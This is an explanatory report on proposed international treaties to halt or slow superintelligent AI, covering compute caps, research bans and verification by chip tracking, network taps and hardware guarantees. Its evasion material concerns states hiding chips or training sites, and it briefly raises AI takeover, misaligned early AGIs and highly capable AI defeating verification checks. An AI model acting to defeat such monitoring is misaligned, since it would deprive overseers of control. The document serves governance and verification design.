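Four of the six cases concern nuclear weapons, which differ from AI in several ways. Governments funded and controlled the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies develop most AI and can lobby against limits. AI also already earns a lot of money. In 1946 many people hoped that atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines, but no large industry depended on it yet. The Montreal Protocol is a closer comparison on both points, because governments successfully restricted a profitable product made by private firms, but those firms had substitutes to sell. Today's AI could provide some of the benefits people hope to get from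 ASI, but probably not enough to satisfy the investors who are funding ASI.

Speed is a more serious difference. SALT took two and a half years to negotiate, about four times as long as China's average lag in AI. On ozone, governments signed a framework convention in 1985 that set aims and procedures but no binding cuts, and added the limits two years later. Finke notes that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. He would therefore impose restrictions at the start and negotiate later about when to relax them.

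There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think the danger of an AI accident is harder to grasp than that of a bomb because it is more theoretical and can sound fantastic. A visible catastrophe would probably make an agreement easier to reach, but it would not be enough, since the Baruch Plan failed the year after Hiroshima. It may not be necessary either, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol after scientists had measured the ozone hole over Antarctica but before they had firmly established its cause.

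Some differences between ASI and nuclear weapons could make an ASI agreement easier to reach. A state with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little by building more, which is why the Soviet Union could get the bomb four years after the United States and still become its equal. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. A government that expected to lose the race to ASI would therefore have more reason to want an agreement than Stalin had, though the leading state would also have more to gain by winning. But the leading state might also lose control of its ASI, a danger the United States did not face with the bomb.

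In 1946, verification and trust between the United States and the Soviet Union both looked hopeless, but the two countries later reached arms control agreements. The Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War, so the SALT negotiators relied on satellites to verify compliance. By 1988, American inspectors were watching Soviet soldiers destroy missiles. The two countries did not need friendly relations to reach an agreement. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using. Scher and colleagues similarly assume very little trust between the United States and China.

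This reply is a strong answer to the claim that rivals can never verify an agreement, but it doesn't show that they can do so in time. Satellites that could count missile silos arrived more than a decade after the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union took four decades to accept inspectors. It is also easier to spot a silo than to tell what a computation is for. Governments signed a treaty banning biological weapons even though they had no good way to check for them, and one of those governments cheated on a huge scale.

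In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on superintelligence. Later treaties support the point about feasibility, since governments limited certain weapons, countries and chemicals one step at a time. But the partial nuclear agreements left thousands of warheads in place, and people survived because nobody used them. If a single uncontrolled ASI could cause a catastrophe, an agreement that stopped most projects but missed one might still fail.

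## What the draft treaties would prohibit

A treaty meant to cover every project that might produce ASI must identify those projects in advance, but nobody knows how much computation or which discovery would be enough. Drafters have therefore looked for things governments can define today: computing power, AI abilities, research, deployment, or the aim of building ASI.

### What a treaty could limit

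A ban on trying to build ASI is the easiest kind to write, and it stays valid when methods change. But it is hard to apply, because a developer can deny having that aim, and someone might build ASI unintentionally. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for banning a technology early, but they think an ASI treaty must also prevent accidents.

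A compute limit applies to large training runs whatever their purpose, but it becomes outdated quickly as methods improve. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year.

A limit on AI capabilities would not have to change as algorithms improved, but developers could check whether a model complied only after training it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes pacing in terms of such a limit, as controlling when developers in a country build AI above a specified level of capability.

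OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki named four problems with this limit: developers' figures are hard to compare, a given figure does not correspond to a particular danger, the limit ignores progress outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could evade the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. The three researchers would accept a perplexity limit as one measure among several.

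Limits on research can stop a better algorithm before anyone uses it on a large scale. They are likely to miss small groups working in private, and drafters have to extend them whenever a new approach looks promising. Violations of limits on deployment are easier to detect, since customers can see what a company sells. These limits protect the public from misuse but, like EU market rules, miss systems that developers do not release.

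### Training runs and chip clusters

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines most of these limits. Article I prohibits developing or deploying ASI, trying to do either, and any activity that materially advances towards it. The draft defines ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so if developers exceed the draft's training limits without permission, other states may presume that they are trying to build ASI.

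The training limits are:

- **Up to 10²² operations:** developers need no permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** developers must submit their code, data and expected number of operations, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to agree.
- **Above 10²⁴:** the draft prohibits the run.
- **Further training of existing models:** the draft prohibits runs above 10²³.

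The limit for existing models is lower because many of them have already passed 10²⁴. In mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 such models, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using these, but they could prevent large modifications. Negotiators would have to ensure that successive rounds of training counted together, since otherwise developers could split a large run into small ones.

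An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the same two thresholds but would let a developer go ahead with a run between them if the treaty's agency did not respond to the proposal within 30 days. The later draft requires explicit approval.

The draft would also give governments 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

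### From operations to chips and days

The cluster limit is meant to make an illegal training run impractically slow. The time a run takes, in seconds, is

operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved).

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low numerical precision that developers use for some training. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half this speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, sixteen H100s do 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and reach 10²² operations in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters, assuming equal efficiency.

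| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (permission needed above this) | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²³ (limit for existing models) | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (limit for new models) | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 6 years | 35 days | 8.4 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 20 years | 117 days | 28 hours |

The draft would hold new training well below the frontier, at less than a tenth of the operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, although developers can now do more with that many operations than they could then. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, would have been three times over the limit. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ operations, and about 30 had done so by 2025, according to MIRI. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used well over 10²⁵.

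Someone might cheat by splitting chips into groups small enough to escape registration. Ten groups of 16 chips, worth about $5 million in total, would reach 10²⁴ operations in 73 days if they could train one model together over the internet without losing speed. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but it would be harder to find than a large data centre. Training over slow connections is still inefficient, and the draft would prohibit research that might make it more efficient.

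### Which research would become illegal

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- methods of training across scattered sites that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or that developers could use to evade the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

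Officials would class each activity as "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but nobody could carry out prohibited work, and governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. The restrictions would initially cover machine learning, but officials could extend them to other approaches, such as AI modelled closely on the brain.

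Research on particular applications would stay legal. The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. Officials could also make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and could allow training runs above 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Companies could keep running existing chatbots, and factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track the chips.

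General research would be difficult to separate from narrow research in practice. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a method for machine translation, which looks like a narrow application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Under their draft, researchers who made such a discovery by accident would have to report it, and officials would try to contain it. Containment might work if few people knew about the discovery, but the inventors of the transformer published it.

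The definition of AI is unsettled. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad and might cover spellcheckers, but they worry that limiting it to machine learning would encourage researchers to pursue ASI by some other method.

### Caps, delays and a late pause

An older draft, published by Miotti in 2023, would also have prohibited systems above 10²⁴ operations, along with any AI that matched human ability across a wide range of tasks. It would have required regulation above 10²¹ operations. The ban covered using and possessing prohibited systems as well as developing them, so governments would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was already on the market. Scher and colleagues leave existing models in use, which makes their draft easier for companies and the public to accept but also more dependent on those models being safe.

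In a June 2026 article, Miotti argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. The article does not propose a numerical threshold. This avoids a dispute over where to set one for now, but negotiators would still need a test for whether a developer had violated the ban.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario, not a treaty text, and it describes slowing the development of ASI rather than halting it. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay ASI until 2040. Developers make all AI research public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and all of them then slowly make their models more capable together. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

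The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests waiting to negotiate treaties until an intelligence explosion is close. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to help decide when AI had reached that point. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for one month and hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and its consequences, including new weapons and the ownership of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

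| Proposal | Main limit | Parties | Duration | Work still permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | No system above 10²⁴ operations; no human-level AI or ASI | Open to all states | Until an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely | Smaller systems, with regulation above 10²¹ |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | No new training above 10²⁴; restricted research | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Until ASI can be developed safely, perhaps decades | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI |
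| MacAskill, 2026 | No frontier development during the pause | United States, and other states that pause | One month, which the convention could extend | AI work outside frontier development |
| Miotti, 2026 | No development of superintelligence | United States first, then other states | No end date | AI short of superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Slow, joint increases in ability; bans on particular research by agreement | United States and China, then other major powers | About a decade | Public research and gradual scaling |

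The biggest disagreement is about when to stop. MacAskill expects leaders to take the danger more seriously once it is close, and he thinks advanced AI could help them deliberate. The United States would also lose little from a one-month pause if it led by more than a month. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments that wait may wait too long. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because preventing training is easier than controlling a model that already exists. MacAskill's plan might work if AI sped up over several months, but it gives negotiators very little time, given that the United States and the Soviet Union needed two and a half years for SALT. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti likewise urges governments not to wait for another warning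 shot.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Scher and colleagues about how humanity would learn to control ASI. In its scenario, developers build somewhat stronger systems and study them before continuing. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on early AGIs to solve alignment, because those AGIs may be misaligned and stronger ones would be more dangerous. A gradual approach gives researchers better evidence about advanced AI but also brings them closer to ASI.

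### As algorithms improve

If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, governments would have to keep lowering the cap on training compute to maintain the same limit on ability. The cap would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.2 × 10²² after four, almost as low as the level at which developers would initially need permission.

The cluster limit would shrink at the same rate. It would be a single H100 after two and a half years and a fifth of one after four years, which is within the range of a home computer. Scher and colleagues don't know whether governments could monitor home computers and think governments should not have to. This is their main reason for restricting research.

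The ban would be useful even if it only slowed progress. If it slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.2, developers would take about 13 years instead of two to cut the necessary computation by a factor of ten. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer brought almost two years of average progress at once, and a secret discovery of that size would make the cap too high before officials knew about it. Miotti's 2023 draft would review its thresholds once a year, which might be too slow. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body make urgent changes that take effect immediately and last up to 30 days.

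The cap of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues proposed is already out of date. They chose it partly because it was slightly below the compute of near-frontier models in August 2025. If algorithms have improved at the usual rate since then, a developer in December 2026 could do as much with 10²⁴ operations as with about 4.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. A treaty would now need a cap of roughly 2.3 × 10²³ to be as strict as the draft was meant to be. Scher and colleagues expected this problem and call their thresholds guesses that need further study.

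### Agents and longer computation

A training cap does not limit what people do with a trained model. A company can let the model compute for longer, or run thousands of copies as agents that use tools and divide up the work. Either may produce results that would otherwise need a stronger model.

The draft is unclear about whether it would prohibit methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Its definition of the techniques used to build frontier models excludes them, but its commentary says the research ban should cover better algorithms for running models. Negotiators would have to choose between leaving a gap in the ban and regulating a large part of the software industry.

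Existing models are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues allowed people to keep using them because, in August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That assumption now looks doubtful, since AI agents do an important part of AI engineering, and in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The research restrictions would still apply to research done by AI, but officials would have to find out what the agents were working on.

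Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. An agreement reached now would therefore probably need to replace the draft's simple permission for current AI with a list of existing models that people could continue to use, or with limits on running the strongest ones.

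One way to limit both training and agents is to cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and uses much more to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

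This kind of cap would cover research by AI agents, which a training cap misses. But a company that doubled its chips could double its research and stay within the 15% cap. Companies would also have a reason to label capabilities research as safety research or customer service.

### The threat to open science

AI researchers are used to publishing their methods, and a ban would make some of their ordinary work illegal. The number of people affected depends on how broadly officials interpret the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and roughly a million work for relevant hardware companies.

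Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable and say it should be as narrow as possible. They cite precedents from nuclear research and biology. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even when a private person produces it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

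These precedents show that governments and scientists sometimes accept limits on research, but they don't show that an AI ban would work. American courts never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the main case in 1979. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996, by which time cryptography was already spreading through commercial software. AI spreads more like cryptography than like nuclear physics, since people can copy code more easily than they can obtain uranium.

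The AI Futures Project would do almost the opposite and open research to everyone. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, as a rough rule, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher could see and run the same experiments. If one country disliked another's work, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it. This approach would restrict open science less and make secret progress harder, but it would also give better algorithms to states and groups outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project with few chips to fall behind the open ones, but that becomes less reassuring as the computation needed for ASI falls.

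Companies would probably resist full transparency too, because it would destroy their trade secrets. The United States would lose much of its lead in algorithms and keep mainly its advantage in chips. China might prefer those terms to a freeze that left it behind, so transparency could serve as a concession to the lagging state.

### What a halt would cost

The most obvious drawback is that the treaties would delay new general-purpose models and their benefits. The limits on chip research would also affect other products, because manufacturers use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips.

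Investors would lose money if developers could not train new models. Scher and colleagues expect costs to industry and financial markets, and they admit that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement. The agreement might also limit the number of AI chips produced each year, so that no state could build up a stockpile and then withdraw. If the US government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners. Some researchers would lose their jobs. There is a precedent for helping them. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

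A halt might also slow some safety research. Researchers often make models safer by changing their training methods, and the same changes can make models more useful. Officials might therefore prohibit work that would have reduced the danger. The exception for safety evaluations helps, but it does not clearly cover new training methods.

The agreement would give governments new powers to track chips and monitor researchers, and some might abuse them. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because between one and ten people might control an aligned ASI. That argument is persuasive to someone who expects ASI soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting a real risk of abuse to guard against a remote danger.

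The total cost depends on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues think five years might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough, so they plan for decades. They argue that leaders could shorten a long halt if the problems proved easier than expected.

They also admit that governments were not willing to accept these burdens in 2025, and that their plan might stop working if AI changed before governments became willing. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests that the United States and China could start by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. But Miotti warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make it possible to build superintelligence with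 too few resources for anyone to monitor.

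## How compliance could be checked

None of these limits would reassure a rival without verification, the methods parties use to check one another's compliance. Most proposals focus on chips, which inspectors can find, restrict and count (United Nations, 2025).

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and divided the work of checking compliance into three tasks: monitoring the chips that governments know about, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI comes to need less computation. Four of the proposals cap training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Exceeding the highest cap takes a thousand times as much computation as exceeding the lowest, so the cap largely determines how small a site inspectors must be able to find.

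### Finding and registering existing chips

When a government joined an agreement, it would declare the AI chips on its territory, with their owners and locations. The other parties could compare this registry with sales records, building permits, electricity use and their own intelligence. If a manufacturer had sold a batch of chips that no registered data centre held, the parties would need an explanation of where the chips went.

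Epoch AI has used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings for only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, 1% of which would be enough to fill a 10,000-chip site.

Governments would probably do better than Epoch AI because they can order companies to hand over private records. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies search for chips, while the United States and China also check on each other independently. Some gaps in the registry would be honest mistakes, so a missing chip would be a reason to investigate but would not by itself prove cheating.

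### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies make the parts. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors would count the chips leaving the factories and those arriving at the data centres, and a diverted chip would show up as a difference between the two counts. The inspectors would need serial numbers and shipping records but not chip designs.

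Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today for a state to build a secret factory for frontier chips. If it became feasible, the factory would still be larger and easier to find than a hidden data centre.

Enforcing export controls on AI chips could give governments some practice at verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes inspections in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security, or an accredited auditor, collects photographs and digital evidence on site and writes a verification report. The tamper-proof cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially, so the paper suggests using a commercial security camera instead.

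### Watching data centres

Inspectors at a declared data centre would first compare the building with its plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at nuclear plants, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing the same to rule out hidden rooms full of chips. Cameras would then show whether anyone moved the chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

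Countries can use satellites and other national technical means, which SALT relied on, to look for undeclared sites without the other side's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling equipment that is rare on buildings of that size. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings.

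Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. Inspectors could therefore use unusual power bills to choose which sites to visit, but could not tell from the bills alone what the sites were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. The number of large sites is at least manageable. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, although this was probably an undercount.

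### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. The data centre's operator won't want to reveal model weights, code or customers' data, least of all to a rival state.

Coarse measurements, such as power use and network traffic, reveal few of an operator's secrets. Training has a recognisable pattern in both, and Ansari reports that software has identified it with 95% accuracy. But those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried the method on an operator who wants to defeat it.

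Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a stronger check that combines network taps with recomputation. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data. An operator who has handed over a hash therefore can't alter the record behind it without the other side noticing. The check has five steps:

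1. Network taps, which are devices on the cables into and out of the data centre, calculate hashes of all the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the data and a log of the jobs it belongs to.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds this data into isolated computers inside its own data centre. They check that it matches the hashes, run the job again, and test whether the agreement allows it.
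5. The computers report whether the sample passed. If it failed, they can point to the suspicious hashes.

The operator fails the test if it can't produce the data or if the data doesn't match its hash. If the second run gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so somebody has to investigate.

The verifier can check a small sample and still have a good chance of catching a cheat. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

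1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, however many records there are. If the operator misreports only 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%. Negotiators would therefore have to decide the smallest violation that matters before setting the number of checks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) adds that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all of the communication, so guards and sensors would have to rule out any untapped connection.

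Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The operator may fear that a foreign tap is stealing secrets, and the verifier may fear that the operator has rigged it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap that doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chip. A glass splitter copies the light signal on its way to the verifier, so the operator can see everything that leaves and recalculate the hashes. Both sides can easily inspect the splitter because it contains no electronics. For the isolated computers, Cankaya would use at least three machines from different suppliers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. No result would leave until their outputs matched.

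Rounding used to complicate recomputation. AI chips round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them, so the same job can give slightly different results. A cheat could blame a mismatch on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports identical results when the type of chip, the software and a few other settings were the same, except with certain routines for compressed models. A program on an ordinary processor also reproduced the calculations of several Nvidia chips exactly, so the verifier would not always need the same hardware. These experiments covered the use of finished models, not training, which is harder to monitor because far more chips exchange far more data.

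Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. They let an operator prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. Producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the overhead of proofs for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven open problems. These methods are still far from being able to prove how a company trained a frontier model.

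Engineers have started to build the taps and the recomputation system. The tap by Cankaya and colleagues was still a specification in June 2026, though they thought a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute decides how to attack the system, and the partners will publish the results even if it fails. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

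### Building the checks into chips

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a device in or around an AI chip that proves compliance with limits on the chip's use or enforces them. In the version Aarne and Petrie discuss, a small "guarantee processor" monitors the chip from inside a sealed enclosure, which disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could report how much computation a training run had used, or stop the run when it reached a cap. Inspectors would have less to do, and the operator would not have to show them its data.

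Two rival states would have to trust the same device. They could design it together in the open and justify every choice to each other. Or each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they think is tolerable.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test some of the finished devices. If they took apart one device in every thousand and a manufacturer had slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 3,000, the chance would be 95%. A cheat who needed only a few hundred would probably get past this test, so the registry and the inspections would also be needed.

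The main problem is time. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If they started at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, most of the world's AI chips would have no meter, and governments would have to guard the chips physically.

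### How large a hidden site would have to be

A simple calculation shows which violations outsiders could hope to see. With an H100 again doing about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the number of chips a hidden site needs is

operations ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × seconds available).

| Size of training run | Chips to finish in 1 month | Chips to finish in 6 months | Chips to finish in 12 months | Power for the 6-month run |
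|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 380 | 64 | 32 | 0.06 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,800 | 640 | 320 | 0.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 38,000 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 6 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 380,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 64 MW |

Satellites would have a good chance of finding a site that could reach 10²⁷ operations in six months, unless its owners had hidden it well. A site that could reach 10²⁶ would use somewhat less than 10 megawatts. To reach the cap of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 64 chips are enough, which cost about $2 million and use about as much power as a small commercial building.

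If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a developer could get the same ability with a tenth of the operations, which would move every project up one row in the table. A model that needed 6,400 chips for six months would need only 640 chips for the same time, or 6,400 chips for 18 days. At the historical rate of progress, algorithms would improve this much in about two years. A project that had needed a site almost large enough for satellites to detect could then use one far too small to detect.

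The estimate is rough. A real project would be larger than the table suggests because developers also need chips for experiments and failed runs, but newer chips do more work each, which would make it smaller. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examined a hidden underwater site with 100,000 chips. It found this feasible only under demanding conditions, mostly because the chips need frequent hands-on maintenance, and concluded that hidden sites on land would be easier to run.

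A low cap therefore depends on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres. If a government controls new production, a hidden site can use only chips that its owners hid before the agreement began.

### Secret projects and banned research

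Because research on better algorithms needs no large site, governments would have to learn about it from people, through interviews, employment records, spies and whistleblowers. A report would rarely prove a violation, but inspectors could use it to decide which site to visit and which records to demand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblower programmes could still work if a developer spread training over many small clusters, which makes searches for large sites less useful.

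Large projects are more likely to leak than small ones. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and each decides independently. With 200 people, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it in that year. With 20 people, the chance is only 18%. Assuming independence overstates these chances, since a government can frighten everyone at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed unproven for years despite its size. A state that is cheating will not protect the people who expose it, so whistleblowers would need a way to report abroad and a safe country to go to.

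As AI agents take over more of the research, interviews will reveal less, but the work will move onto chips that inspectors can monitor. Cankaya proposes that AI inspectors inside the isolated computers read samples of the agents' work and look for forbidden uses. Officials would still have to define banned research clearly enough for a program to recognise it.

### Reasons for doubt

The chips are already scattered, and with perhaps a million unaccounted for, no government could be sure that it had found them all. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that if new production is under control, governments have to solve this problem only once, when the agreement begins. Their argument is good for the first few years but gets weaker as algorithms improve, because the same hidden chips can then train a more capable model.

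Inspection may also be a cover for spying. The taps and isolated computers give model weights strong protection, since the operator can see every message that leaves. Cankaya acknowledges that a malicious device could still leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, and proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults. Inspectors on site are harder to control. They would learn where the most valuable data centres are and how their owners guard them, which would help a state that wanted to sabotage the centres. Military systems would be even harder to inspect. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

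Much of the equipment also doesn't exist yet. In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Newer designs therefore let each side bring its own electronics. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI could not defeat.

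Supporters answer that the checks don't have to be perfect, because a government that cheats would have to get past every layer every time to stay hidden. But even a small chance of success might tempt a government that thought ASI would give it decisive power.

False alarms could do as much damage as missed violations. A check might fail because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the verifier treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, a mistake Cankaya compares to the overconfident claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. If it accepted every excuse, the checks would deter nobody. Before any dispute arises, the two sides would need to agree on a series of further disclosures that would lead to a clear finding.

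### What governments could use now

| Group | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Satellite and infrared images, intelligence, sales and supplier records | They miss small or well-hidden sites |
| Needing development | Network taps with recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs, meters on chips | Nobody has tested them at frontier scale against a determined state |
| Needing a rival's trust or consent | Registries, factory tracking, inspections, cameras, interviews | Governments know how to do these, but a rival can refuse them |

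Hardware-enabled guarantees need further development, and the parties to an agreement would have to trust them. The same is true of confidential computing, a security feature of some existing chips that can confirm which model is running. It gives little protection against an expert with physical access to the chip, and it requires the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer. For most of the best chips, China would have to trust an American company.

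*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the two countries could verify together and the limits of such verification. The researchers argue that verification could make more cooperation possible on risks that cross borders.

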